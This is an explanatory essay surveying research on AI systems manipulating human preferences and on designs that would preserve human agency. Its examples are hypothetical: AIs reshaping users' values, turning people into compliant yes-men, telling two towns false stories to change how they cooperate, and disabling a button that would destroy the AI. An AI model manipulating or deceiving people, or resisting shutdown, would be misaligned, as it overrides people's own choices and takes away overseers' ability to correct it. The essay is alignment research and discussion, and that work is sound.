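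In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, and he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and that the AI counts each step according to what Bob wants at the time. If it shows him conspiracy theories for *H* steps, its total is

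$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

Always showing Bob conspiracy theories yields a total reward of −100 over one step, 0 over two, +100 over three and +800 over ten. This is the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps, because the later rewards outweigh the penalty from his original objection.

Carroll and colleagues proved that this holds beyond these particular numbers, for cases with two states of mind where the person can't change back. If the average score per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change, because the gain grows with every step and eventually exceeds the one-time loss in score.

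Making the AI look only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it can make the AI more likely to use other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click immediately but later makes readers trust the website less. An AI that ignores the future will always choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may learn to avoid it.

Engineers might instead tell the AI to judge everything by Bob's original wishes, so that it gains nothing by changing them. That works if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the AI learns what he wants, it will keep showing them to him. If he later loses interest, the AI will turn him back into a believer, because his original self would have wanted that. This locks in his original wishes, and asking him again every year wouldn't necessarily help, since by then he may ask for more of the same.

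Judging an AI by a person's original wishes can also lead it to change those wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant motivates him to become one, and he finds that he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it is judged by his original wishes, even though every further step scores −10 by his new ones.

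Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an AI could have when people's wishes change:

| Objective | How the AI judges each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's wishes at that moment | It gains by giving people wishes that score higher |
| Final reward | By the person's wishes at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so it influences Bob even if there is only one step |
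| Initial reward | By the person's wishes at the start | It locks those wishes in, or leaves people like Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | By the wishes the person would have had without the AI | It can't help people improve on those wishes, and it may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the person's wishes at that moment, but it must leave their development as it would have been | It may be able to do almost nothing |
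| Myopic reward | By the person's wishes at that moment, ignoring all later steps | It still chooses clickbait, and it can't plan |
| Privileged reward | By one set of wishes that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose that set, and the AI may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | By all the wishes the person could come to have, none of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

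The last objective, one of their own proposals, uses a test called unambiguous desirability ("UD"). The AI must choose a policy that passes this test and that no other passing policy improves on for everyone. In Bob's case, the test rules out even a single conspiracy theory because the original Bob would be worse off. It would also stop an AI from teaching mathematics to a pupil if some version of her that the AI might produce would rather not have learned any. So all eight objectives either permit bad influence or are so cautious that they often favour inaction.

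A better formula may not solve this. Suppose the −100 represents a boy's dislike of his first violin lesson and the +100 his later love of playing. The numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would want the AI to keep the lessons going. The mathematics can't distinguish the two cases unless somebody decides which changes are good and adds that judgment to the formula.

### Comparing people with how they would otherwise have been

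Several proposals try to avoid that decision by choosing a baseline. The AI counts it as manipulation to move a person away from what she would have wanted under some other condition. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give safe goals to an AI that works like a human brain, reviews the main versions in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He was looking for a definition that would still work even if the AI searched for loopholes.

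The most obvious baseline is what the person would want if the AI did nothing. Max Harms, another AI-safety researcher, proposed it in 2024 as a stopgap, while admitting that he couldn't formally separate good counsel from manipulation. His version penalises both, so it would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone, because the conversation might change that person's values. Byrnes judged the plan more harshly than Harms did, because plain facts also change what people want.

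Harms replied that he meant to protect people's *terminal values*, the things they want for their own sake, and not their plans for getting them. By this standard, an AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection.

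But the adviser in the river town would not count as a manipulator under this distinction, because he changed only the official's plan, not her values.

The baseline also includes whatever other people would have done to her. If a swindler would have talked her into new values had the AI done nothing, an AI that protects her moves her away from the baseline and counts as the manipulator. This would be less of a problem if she were compared only with how she would be if the AI paused for the next minute, but that test might miss a change too slow to notice in any single minute.

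A more ambitious baseline is what the person would conclude after unlimited time to think in good conditions. On this view, an AI counsels her if it moves her towards those conclusions and manipulates her if it moves her away. This handles the cracked bearings example well, since she would presumably have wanted to know about them. Byrnes considers the idea worth pursuing but doubts that ideal reflection has a definite result. Someone with unlimited time might go mad, and many people might never reach true beliefs. An AI that trusted its own estimate of her ideal conclusions might also ignore what she says now.

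One commenter described a version from the Alignment Research Center that relies on many possible future selves rather than a single ideal self. The AI considers the versions of a person that could result from each of its possible actions, and takes an action only if those versions approve of it on the whole. Suppose it could show her an advertisement so persuasive that she would devote her life to making paper clips. The version of her who saw it would approve. But most of the others would never have seen it, and they would hate that future when they asked the AI to describe it.

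The method helps less when opinions are more evenly divided. Suppose one experience would make her favor cats over dogs by one unit on some scale, and no experience would have the opposite effect. If her future selves who have the experience count as much as those who don't, the compromise is half a unit. If creating the experience takes a strange and complicated plan, the AI might give less weight to the selves who have it, which makes the compromise smaller. How far the AI may change her therefore depends on how it weights her possible future selves.

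### An AI that doesn't mind what people end up wanting

An AI might not need a baseline if it had no preference about what people end up wanting. It would give relevant information to the official, and she might change her mind, but it wouldn't have chosen the information to steer her in a particular direction. This fits the adviser's case better than the baselines do, because his apparent wrong was picking the report to get a closure.

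Byrnes finds this idea attractive but thinks it would make AI useless for the job he most wants it to do, discovering and explaining important and surprising truths. A good teacher notices where a pupil is confused and keeps trying new explanations until she understands. That means choosing words for their effect on her beliefs, which in turn affect what she wants. An AI that didn't care whether she understood would give her explanations that nobody could follow. One reader suggested that the AI should try to make people understand the evidence fully but not care what they conclude from it. That would allow good teaching about one report, but it wouldn't settle which of three reports the AI should explain when the official has time for only one.

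Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, worked out a precise form of indifference. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are their example. An ordinary AI chooses the action *a* that maximises its expected reward, including whatever reward it gets by changing the delicate part, *Z*. Theirs maximises

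$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,\right],$$

where *U* is the total reward and *Z*<sub>ā</sub> is the state that the delicate part would have been in after some default action *ā*. The AI calculates as if its choice had no effect on *Z*. It therefore can't gain, in its own calculation, by changing people.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a man is standing on the path and the robot can pass only by pushing him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues treat the man's position as delicate, so their agent plans as if he will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing him would then achieve nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, the agent detects that the path is clear and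 takes the short way. It responds to changes in the delicate part without causing them for its own benefit.

A simulation of a news recommender was less reassuring. The simulated users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and an ordinary recommender made their tastes more and more predictable. The new objective slowed this drift without much loss of accuracy but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose at random changed the simulated users' tastes a little. An accurate one changes tastes more, because it keeps showing people the topics they already like. The method makes an AI safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say nobody knows how to prove stability. The condition would fail, for instance, if the articles that interested someone most also radicalised her.

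Engineers also have to decide which parts of a person's mind to treat as delicate. If they treat only the official's values as delicate, an AI can still choose reports for their effect on her beliefs, as the adviser did. If they include her beliefs as well, the AI calculates as if no report could teach her anything, so it has no reason to give her the useful one, which was the tutor's problem.

Another approach is to look for signs of manipulation from outside. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Stuart Armstrong considers an AI whose task is to satisfy whatever wishes a person agrees to. Suppose the AI can score 5 points if an official wants safe bridges above all, and 8 if she wants fast ambulances. If it can change what she wants, it will make her want fast ambulances. Now suppose engineers double the points for safety, so that safe bridges are worth 10. This makes no difference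 to an AI that takes her wishes as given, but one that can change them will now make her want safe bridges. Armstrong suggests that something is wrong if such small changes in an AI's scoring lead to different human values.

The test detects an AI that turns people into fanatics for a particular cause, but not one that turns them into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests. A compliant official is useful to the AI under either scoring system, so it would make her compliant in both cases. Because her final values wouldn't depend on the scoring system, the AI would pass the test.

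A reader of Byrnes's essay proposed testing for manipulation by looking at the people the AI talks to. If an AI is manipulating people into wanting pink ponies, we can predict what they will end up wanting without knowing anything about them. If it is giving counsel, the prediction requires knowing what each person is like. This test would catch the yes-men, who all end up agreeing with the AI whatever they were like before, but it would also wrongly flag a teacher who convinces a whole class that 91 isn't prime. The reader recognized that good advice should sometimes lead very different people to the same answer.

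### Whether there is anything to define

Byrnes argues that all these failures arise because people understand manipulation through an intuition about free will that doesn't match how minds work. We picture a self inside each person that wants things and acts, without anything causing it to want them. When something happens, we trace the causes back until we reach such a self. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back to Bob and stop there, so we say that Bob used Ahmed.

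According to Byrnes, no uncaused self exists. Everyone's deepest wishes come from biology and circumstances, including what other people have said to them. We mostly don't notice this because we can't predict one another very well. The better someone can model a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether she made a decision herself or somebody made her do it. A programmer doesn't wonder whether he is respecting the wishes of a piece of code, and Byrnes expects a very capable AI to see people in much the same way. It could choose not to think about its effects on them, but its model of them would contain no distinction between effects that respect their agency and effects that override it.

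People get by with the intuition even when they know it is mistaken. The moon seems to follow us as we walk, but people who calculate its trajectory rely on physics and ignore how it looks. An AI that used an accurate model of people to plan what to say might likewise ignore the intuitive model, which is the only one in which the idea of manipulation belongs.

The idea of manipulation doesn't seem to hold back people who are good at influencing others. They call what they do inspiration or leadership. Byrnes fears that an AI would do the same. An AI with the goals of giving people pleasure and respecting social norms might slowly shift those norms until everyone accepted a life of drugged bliss, while treating each step as helpful advice.

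Some readers objected that we can describe many cases of manipulation without any picture of free will. For example, one person tells another something false, and she acts on it in a way that serves his preferences instead of hers. Harms added that "wanting" can have an ordinary meaning, as when a control system keeps pushing an error towards zero. Neither idea needs an uncaused self, and Byrnes agrees that precise notions can overlap with the muddled ones. But the description of lying doesn't cover the adviser, who told the truth, and the control-theory account defines what it is to have a goal, but not which ways of changing a goal are acceptable.

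Another reader thought people could judge for themselves what counts as manipulation. They could tell an AI to report anything it does that they might consider manipulative, and object to anything they disliked. A critic replied that an AI with a goal of its own would gain by steering them away from asking, or by finding methods they wouldn't recognise as manipulation. The reader answered that an AI whose main goal was to follow the instruction would have no reason to do either. They disagree about whether engineers can build such an AI, and a definition of manipulation wouldn't resolve that.

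John Wentworth, a researcher who hopes to find exact definitions for such concepts, gave the most interesting argument that manipulation has one. A general intelligence solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones, so it probably has parts that work on separate subgoals. A part could often do better at its own subgoal by taking over another part and making it work on that subgoal too. If the parts did this all the time, the system could never finish anything complicated, so any working mind must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth suspects that there is one natural way to do this, which people may already use without knowing how, but he admitted that his argument doesn't reveal what it is.

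Byrnes answered with the example of a woman who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry her wool sweater. The dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time but shrink it. She still wants to look nice, so using that setting strikes her as a bad idea. Byrnes thinks this is because she has one set of wishes, which stays in the background while she attends to the dryer, much as someone looking at one corner of a painting remains aware of the rest. He doesn't think it is because one part of her mind respects another.

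Someone in the thread replied that the drying problem would be more likely to take over her attention than to delete her other goal, and that people often get so absorbed in a subgoal that they forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed that people do this, but said they notice afterwards and learn from it. For AI, he concludes only that it should keep people's wishes in mind and drop ideas that would offend them. That plan is old, and it leaves open what to do when the AI can change what offends them.

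Wentworth's argument has another weakness even if he is right about minds. The parts of a mind serve a common goal, which gives them a standard for when one has interfered with another, but an AI and the official may have no common goal. Byrnes makes a related point that an AI that wants paper clips will avoid being manipulated out of that goal because it would then make fewer paper clips. People, however, are still finding out what they want, and they need protection for that process as well as for their present wishes.

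Abram Demski, another researcher who replied to Byrnes, suggested giving up the word "manipulation" and asking which changes of mind are *legitimate*. He starts from a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which says how far to trust one's own future opinions. For any claim *A* and probability *r*,

$$P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = r) = r.$$

If the official learned that she would think the bridge 90% likely to be unsafe after reading all three reports, she should think that now, but not if she learned that a bottle of whisky would lead her to the same view. Demski calls a change legitimate if the person can trust it in this way. This distinction explains why many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more.

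The principle gives a clear answer about the adviser without relying on free will or falsehood. Suppose the official knew that he would always hand her whichever report would alarm her most. She would then expect to be alarmed on Friday whatever the state of the bridge, so her alarm would tell her little about it and she wouldn't trust it. But she doesn't know how he chooses, so she does trust her alarm. An AI that used this test would have to estimate what she would think if she knew how it had picked its words, and people can disagree about that too. Demski expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values.

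Demski proposes training an AI to respect legitimacy without writing down a definition of it. People have a slow way of changing their minds that they trust, and an AI could learn to predict where it will lead them by studying their opinions and how those opinions shift over time. Byrnes thought "legitimate" described what people want from an AI better than "non-manipulative" did, but he didn't consider it an exact definition, and he doesn't know how to give such an abstract goal to the kind of AI he studies. Demski acknowledges that an AI trained this way could also mistakenly judge people's feedback to be illegitimate, which would give it a reason to ignore their corrections.

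## Designing an AI that leaves decisions to people

Nobody has yet defined manipulation well enough for a machine to avoid it, so some researchers have tried to design an AI that stays out of people's decisions. Such an AI might help everyone through fixed rules, have no preference about what people choose, aim to protect their ability to choose, or carry out what they would have decided if the AI had never existed.

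### Rules that stay the same for everyone

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) starts by asking why courts usually follow earlier decisions, even though later judges know more. The standard explanation is that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they can predict what courts will do. A judge who looked for the best solution to each case separately would make planning harder.

Human helpers leave people plenty to do because they can't foresee or arrange everything. A superintelligent AI might help a person so thoroughly that nothing she did would affect how her life turned out. She might also stop trying because she could rely on the help, as some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds do. The AI could keep her motivated by hiding its help, but Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

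Suppose an AI predicts that a woman will earn $999,750. It wants her to have at least a million dollars, so it gives her $250. She seems to have earned 99.975% of the money herself. But if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given her the whole million. A second AI gives her a million dollars whatever she does:

| What she earns | Total if the AI makes up the difference | Total if the AI always gives a million |
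|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If she works hard, the second AI gives her 4,000 times as much as the first, yet it leaves her more control, because every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer. She would not have that extra control if the AI had picked the sum to make her total exactly $1,999,750. It would then be doing the same as the first AI with a higher target, even though it would pay her the same amount as before. A commenter suggested judging the AI by what it would have paid if she had worked more or less. Those payments are easier to check than the AI's reasoning, because an experimenter can vary a simulated woman's effort and record what the AI pays.

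Yudkowsky proposes that the AI improve the rules of the world and then leave people alone. The rules should be stable and simple enough for people to use, as they use gravity. People don't pray for exceptions to gravity because they know there are none. In the river town, the AI might inspect every bridge in March and publish all the results in the same format, whatever it expected the official to do with them. She could plan her budget around the inspections.

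Rules without exceptions will sometimes do harm. If a bearing cracks in April, the AI has to keep quiet until the following March or break its rule. A rule that allows for emergencies has to define them, and each addition makes the rules harder to follow. One reader expected that the rules people actually want would be too complicated to apply without intelligence, so people would still be living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky answered that judges also reason in complicated ways, and that people can predict them by reasoning similarly. But he admitted that even in this sense, a world with meddling beings smarter than people would be less predictable. He thinks modern law already fails the test because nobody can know all of it, and suggested that a person should be able to read every law in a month.

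### Having no preference about what people choose

An AI with *slack* could arrange for someone to sip her water at 10:04:22 but is indifferent to whether she does. The simplest way to build this, making the AI ignore small differences in value, fails if the AI compares whole plans. Suppose it treats two outcomes as equal if their values differ by less than one unit. It won't interfere with a single sip of water, but it would still arrange a thousand small decisions worth 0.9 units each, because together they are worth 900 units. Slack therefore has to cover whole kinds of decision, whatever their importance, so the AI would have to be indifferent to what the official does about bridges even when lives depend on it.

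Under the objective that Farquhar and colleagues proposed, an AI plans as if it couldn't change any part of the world that engineers mark as delicate. If that part is a person's views, the AI needs an estimate of how those views would develop by default. Engineers could simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, assume some typical rate of change, or assume no change at all. When the AI's decisions span more than one step, experiments alone can't establish the effect that the method relies on, so engineers also need a good simulation or extra assumptions.

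Slack also protects people only if their views are stable enough that an indifferent AI is unlikely to harm them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be this stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. That is less reassuring if most of the influence comes from one AI that everybody uses.

*Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* includes another reader's suggestion that a friendly AI might decline to predict certain choices. An AI that hasn't worked out how the official will respond to each report can't choose a report for its effect on her. But it would have to avoid forecasts about groups too, because knowing which message works slightly better on average was enough to decide the vote of a large council of independent members. It also could no longer tell when people were going to misread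 a warning.

Another problem with indifference is that an AI with no preference about people's decisions may have no reason to protect those decisions when they get in the way of something it does want. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a superintelligence could value non-coercion for its own sake. Things that already exist, such as a town's council, would then keep some autonomy because they were there first, even if the AI could replace them with something better.

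### Measuring what a person can bring about

An AI that is supposed to protect people's agency needs some way to measure it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure called *empowerment*, which is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens later. In the version that most later researchers use, it is

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S),$$

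where *A* is the action, *S* is the later state of the world and *p*(*a*) is the probability of choosing each action. *I*(*A*; *S*), the mutual information, is the amount of uncertainty about *S* that disappears when an observer learns *A*. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

Suppose the official can give eight different orders about the bridge, such as closing it, limiting the weight of lorries or making it one-way. If each order has a different result, her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Now suppose an AI intercepts the orders and makes four of them result in a closed bridge and the other four in an open one. She can still give eight orders, but her empowerment has fallen to log₂ 2, or 1 bit, even if she never notices the change.

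Empowerment doesn't detect a change in what she wants. If the AI leaves all eight orders working and talks her into wanting the bridge closed, her empowerment is still 3 bits, because the formula takes the maximum over every way she might choose, regardless of how she does choose. An AI that could persuade her to make any decision it liked would receive a perfect score for preserving her agency.

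Some researchers drop the maximum and use the probabilities with which people actually act. This version would fall to zero if the AI made the official give the same order every time. But it would also be zero for an official who closes every dangerous bridge because she cares about safety, so it doesn't distinguish having firm values from having no power. It also doesn't detect AI influence that leaves an official's choices as varied as before. If she used to give all eight orders equally often for her own reasons and now does so for the AI's, the measure stays at 3 bits.

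### The case for making people powerful

Jacob Cannell makes the fullest case for giving an AI the goal of empowering people in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). People want very different things, but more knowledge, health, wealth and time would help nearly all of them pursue what they want. An AI that gave people these would help them without needing to know what they valued. It also wouldn't hold them to values they might later outgrow, whereas an AI with a detailed but mistaken list of human values could make the mistakes permanent.

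Cannell cites experiments by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which a simulated assistant had to increase another agent's options without knowing its goal. The assistant opened doors and, when it planned far enough ahead, moved out of the agent's way. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the agent's path to an area with few options, even though the agent wanted to go there.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a language model that helps people write code. The model writes the longest continuation that a second model rates as predictable enough, and leaves the rest to the programmer. It might fill in routine lines and stop at a design decision. For the official, a similar assistant would write the letterhead and leave a gap for "closed" or "open". This division of labour is sensible with today's models, but it depends on their being unable to predict such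 decisions, because a model that could predict every word she was going to write would leave her no gaps.

Readers of Cannell's essay also worried that an AI designed to give someone as many options as possible would favor her saving money and never spending it, since even a good meal uses up options. One commenter compared two things an AI might do on a Monday. It could gather resources and give them to her on Tuesday, or it could brainwash her into being more power-hungry, so that she gathered more for herself from Tuesday onwards. The commenter couldn't see how the formula would rank the first higher.

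Cannell replied that it would be more effective for an AI more capable than people to create the wealth itself than to brainwash her into doing so. For saving and spending, he would match the AI's patience to the person's, or have the AI learn what people want in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term, which explains the "almost" in his title. His reply about brainwashing holds only while her mind isn't what limits her. Cannell accepts that it could eventually become the limit and that the AI would then have reason to change parts of it, but he thinks the changes would probably be in her long-term interest. The commenter, however, had argued that the values that make a future worth having are the ones an AI would have least reason to keep, because they don't make anyone more powerful.

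Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) reports that David Abel proved that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its *plasticity*, which is roughly how far the world shapes what the agent does. An AI that maximised someone's empowerment might therefore also make her less able to learn.

Empowering one person can also take power from others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate their work. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to empower one user in randomly generated grid worlds that also contained a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96% of the worlds. Bystander actions that had led to different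 results with a randomly acting assistant now led to the same result. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, so a better objective might avoid some of it.

### A version that allows for mistakes and other people

The original measure also credits people with power they can't use. As Cannell points out, some sequence of keystrokes would give almost anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody knows which. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead measure a person's power by the goals she could realistically achieve:

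$$\text{power} = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^2.$$

Here *C<sub>g</sub>* is the probability that she would achieve goal *g* if she had it, reduced a little for delay. It is estimated from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. If she is certain to achieve whichever of two goals she chooses, she has 1 bit. If she has a 50% chance with each of four goals, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and she has 0 bits. Squaring makes the measure favour a few reliable options over many doubtful ones.

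Heitzig and Potham then combine everyone's power using a formula that gives little weight to gains for people who already have a lot. If eight people start with one bit of power each, then at one setting of the formula, no increase in the other seven people's power can make up for taking away one person's only bit.

An AI with this objective wouldn't offer people more options than they can cope with. It would ask for confirmation before acting on an order that might be a mistake. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and don't mind short delays, it would typically ask once. It would also make binding commitments about its behaviour, because people can achieve more when they know what it will do. Predictable rules therefore follow from the objective, whereas Yudkowsky had to propose them as a separate requirement.

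The same design also leads to bad behavior. The AI would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, since people would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if true ones would make them cooperate less. For example, it could tell each of two towns that the other had already agreed to pay for half of a bridge. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for such lies. But their sum covers every goal a person might have and gives no extra weight to the goals she does have. They consider this an advantage, because the AI can't be wrong about goals it never tries to guess. It also means the AI could completely change what the official wants without affecting her score, as long as she could still have achieved her old goals.

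### An AI that does exactly what people intend

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI faithful to people's intentions would not automatically preserve their agency, even though most people intend to keep it. People's intentions come partly from their surroundings, which now include the AI. If the AI has to satisfy many wishes at once, it can do better by making people care less about some of them. People might not notice, because they can still feel in control after losing it.

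*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* simulates a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally good in the long run. The value of each action drifts at random. An AI that knows the person's values perfectly recommends the best action at each step and nudges its value up with 1/200 of the force of the random drift. According to a LessWrong summary of the same title, the person had only one action left after 10,000 steps. The person also received much more reward than without the AI, so the change would have looked like an improvement on a measure of satisfaction.

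Random drift may partly explain the result. A constant push that weak would need 40,000 steps to move a value as far as random drift typically does in that time. By supporting whichever action was ahead, the AI may mostly have kept it from falling back. The model of a person is also very simple. A real person might get bored or notice that she always does the same thing.

Mitelut and colleagues want AI to score agency separately from everything else and to be penalized for any action that removes goals a person could have pursued later. A commenter on a summary of their work objected that wanting to keep one's options is a human value, so an AI that had learned human values properly would respect it anyway. The reply was that values are flexible, and that agency needs special priority because an AI could otherwise weaken people's desire for it along with their other desires. This is a good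 reason for treating agency separately. But because people may not notice the loss, Mitelut and colleagues also conclude that AI systems should increasingly judge how much agency people have, which requires a great deal of trust in the systems that might be taking it away.

### Decisions people would have made without the AI

Nesov gives more weight to what a person wants than the empowerment measures do. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* starts from the fact that the same person can end up with very different views, depending on what happens to her. A superintelligence that controls what happens to her can therefore choose which views she ends up with, but it can't control all the lives she might have lived, taken together. Nesov proposes that the AI consider many of these hypothetical histories and discard the ones in which something rewrites her mind. In the remaining histories,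 there might be no superintelligence or unusually skilled swindler, or her thinking might improve gently with tools she chooses to use. Her decisions in those histories show what she would legitimately decide.

The AI then has to carry out those decisions without contributing to them. If it supplied the answer within a history in which a person hadn't asked for help, that history would no longer show what she would have decided. This is why Nesov says a superintelligence can't replace people's decisions, however intelligent it is. It still has to find out what they would decide.

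It is hard to decide which histories should count. Suppose an AI works through 1,000 versions of the week before the official's deadline, and she closes the bridge in 620 of them, including 250 in which she did so after a newspaper campaign about collapsing bridges. If the campaign counts as manipulation, those 250 weeks drop out, and she closes the bridge in only 370 of the remaining 750, or 49%. The AI would then possibly leave the bridge open, though it would have closed it based on all 1,000 weeks. In *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, Nesov had earlier used the word *membrane* for the boundary between inputs that may reach a person and inputs that would warp her, but the term doesn't settle which side a newspaper campaign belongs on.

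Nesov admits that which histories are legitimate, and how to combine them, is open to interpretation. He would mostly leave this to the person herself, as she is within the histories, hoping to reach a set of histories in which the versions of her approve of that set. As with the pollster's forecasts, however, there may be more than one such set. If a woman was raised in a strict sect, the versions of her who stayed might regard all the histories in which she left as corrupted, and the versions who left might think the same of those in which she stayed. The AI would therefore have to decide which versions of her to ask before it could leave the question to her.

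The design may also preserve people's decisions without leaving them anything to do. Nesov accepts that a person could continue to have influence even if she existed only in the superintelligence's imagination, though he suspects most readers will find this hard to accept. In a milder version, the official would read in the newspaper that the AI had closed the bridge because she would have closed it. One commenter feared that people who deferred to an AI in this way would never develop the skills they need to choose freely.

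### Who decides how much room people get

Someone has to choose the settings for all of these designs: write the rules, choose which decisions get slack, fix the values in Heitzig and Potham's formulas and say which histories count. A designer who bars the AI from influencing political beliefs but not consumer tastes has decided how much of everyone's life it may steer. If the AI chooses the settings itself, it resembles the kind master, who lets people do as they like but can stop whenever he wishes.

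People have always lived under rules they didn't write, such as the constitutions their ancestors left them. Whether people can change an AI's settings later matters more than whether they chose them. If they can, the AI may be able to persuade them to give it more freedom, but if they can't, they have to live with the guesses of people who had no experience of superintelligence. Binding commitments help with the first problem, since an AI that can't break its promise gains less by persuading people that they no longer want it kept, but they also make those early guesses harder to change.

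People might also do better with less room. An AI that knows far more than they do could prevent disasters that they would never see coming. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, explores this through the imaginary memoirs of humans who serve ants. In each one, the humans try to do what the ants would want in the ants' own terms, under a different restriction:

| What the humans may do | What happens |
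|---|---|
| Help with tasks that the ants understand | They build bridges and spear anteaters, but never study disease, and colonies collapse |
| Anything that gives them the satisfaction of protecting ants | They farm anteaters and release them near colonies, so that they can kill them |
| Study freely, but help only as before | They identify a deadly fungus and leave the ants to die of it |
| Only inform the ants | They can point out food and predators, but can't explain infection |
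| Act only in ways that the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not make an antifungal drug |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants, who never leave Earth |
| Whatever they conclude the ants would want | A divided council has some ants accelerated to nearly the speed of light |

Several of these restrictions resemble the designs for AI. The humans who may only inform the ants are like an AI that only answers questions. Yudkowsky's simple rules would also limit help to what people can follow, so they might rule out something like the antifungal drug. The council in the last memoir faces a version of Nesov's problem, because ants have no view about travelling near the speed of light, and an ant that could form one would be a very different creature. Conitzer concludes that no form of alignment seems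 completely satisfactory when one side understands so much more than the other, though he allows that some people may be willing to settle for one of these outcomes.

The stories are less useful for thinking about autonomy than about safety. As far as anyone knows, ants don't want to run their own affairs, so they lose nothing when humans decide for them. People do want to, and an official may reasonably prefer a somewhat worse bridge policy that she worked out herself. But few people would accept dying of an infection so that they could work out the treatment themselves. The gap between a superintelligence and people may also be smaller than the one between humans and ants. Conitzer considers the possibility that people could still follow a superintelligence's reasoning with a lot of effort and help. Leaving decisions to people would then do much less harm, because the AI could explain the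 fungus. But he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding.

Conitzer also thinks the case for intervention depends on whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence is more likely than people to discover them, and people might feel more comfortable leaving things to it. But the facts might be unwelcome. Conitzer asks whether people would accept them if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

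One compromise would let the AI act freely against dangers that could end people's choices altogether, such as epidemics, and leave decisions about bridges to the town. The residents would have to choose which decisions to hand over without knowing what the AI knows, or else ask the AI which ones to hand over.

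## Strengthening human judgement: training, enhancement and brain implants

Some researchers and entrepreneurs want to make people better able to keep up with AI, rather than design an AI that stays out of people's decisions. If the danger comes from the gap between human and machine ability, training, better tools, genetic selection or brain implants could narrow that gap by making people more capable.

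Supporters of this approach disagree about what should happen to AI in the meantime. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for a worldwide halt to large-scale development of general AI. They might make an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They would use the time to raise human intelligence, mainly so that smarter researchers could figure out how to build AI safely.

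Elon Musk wants to merge people with AI. In September 2026 he told Chinese state television that people communicate at 100 bits per second at most, while computers exchange trillions. He said that for an AI, talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree. He argued that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines, according to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026). His company Neuralink makes brain implants for this purpose, though he conceded that present devices fall far short of it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has co-founded a rival called Merge Labs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the rival's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximise human "ability, agency, and experience".

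### Fifteen minutes as a language model

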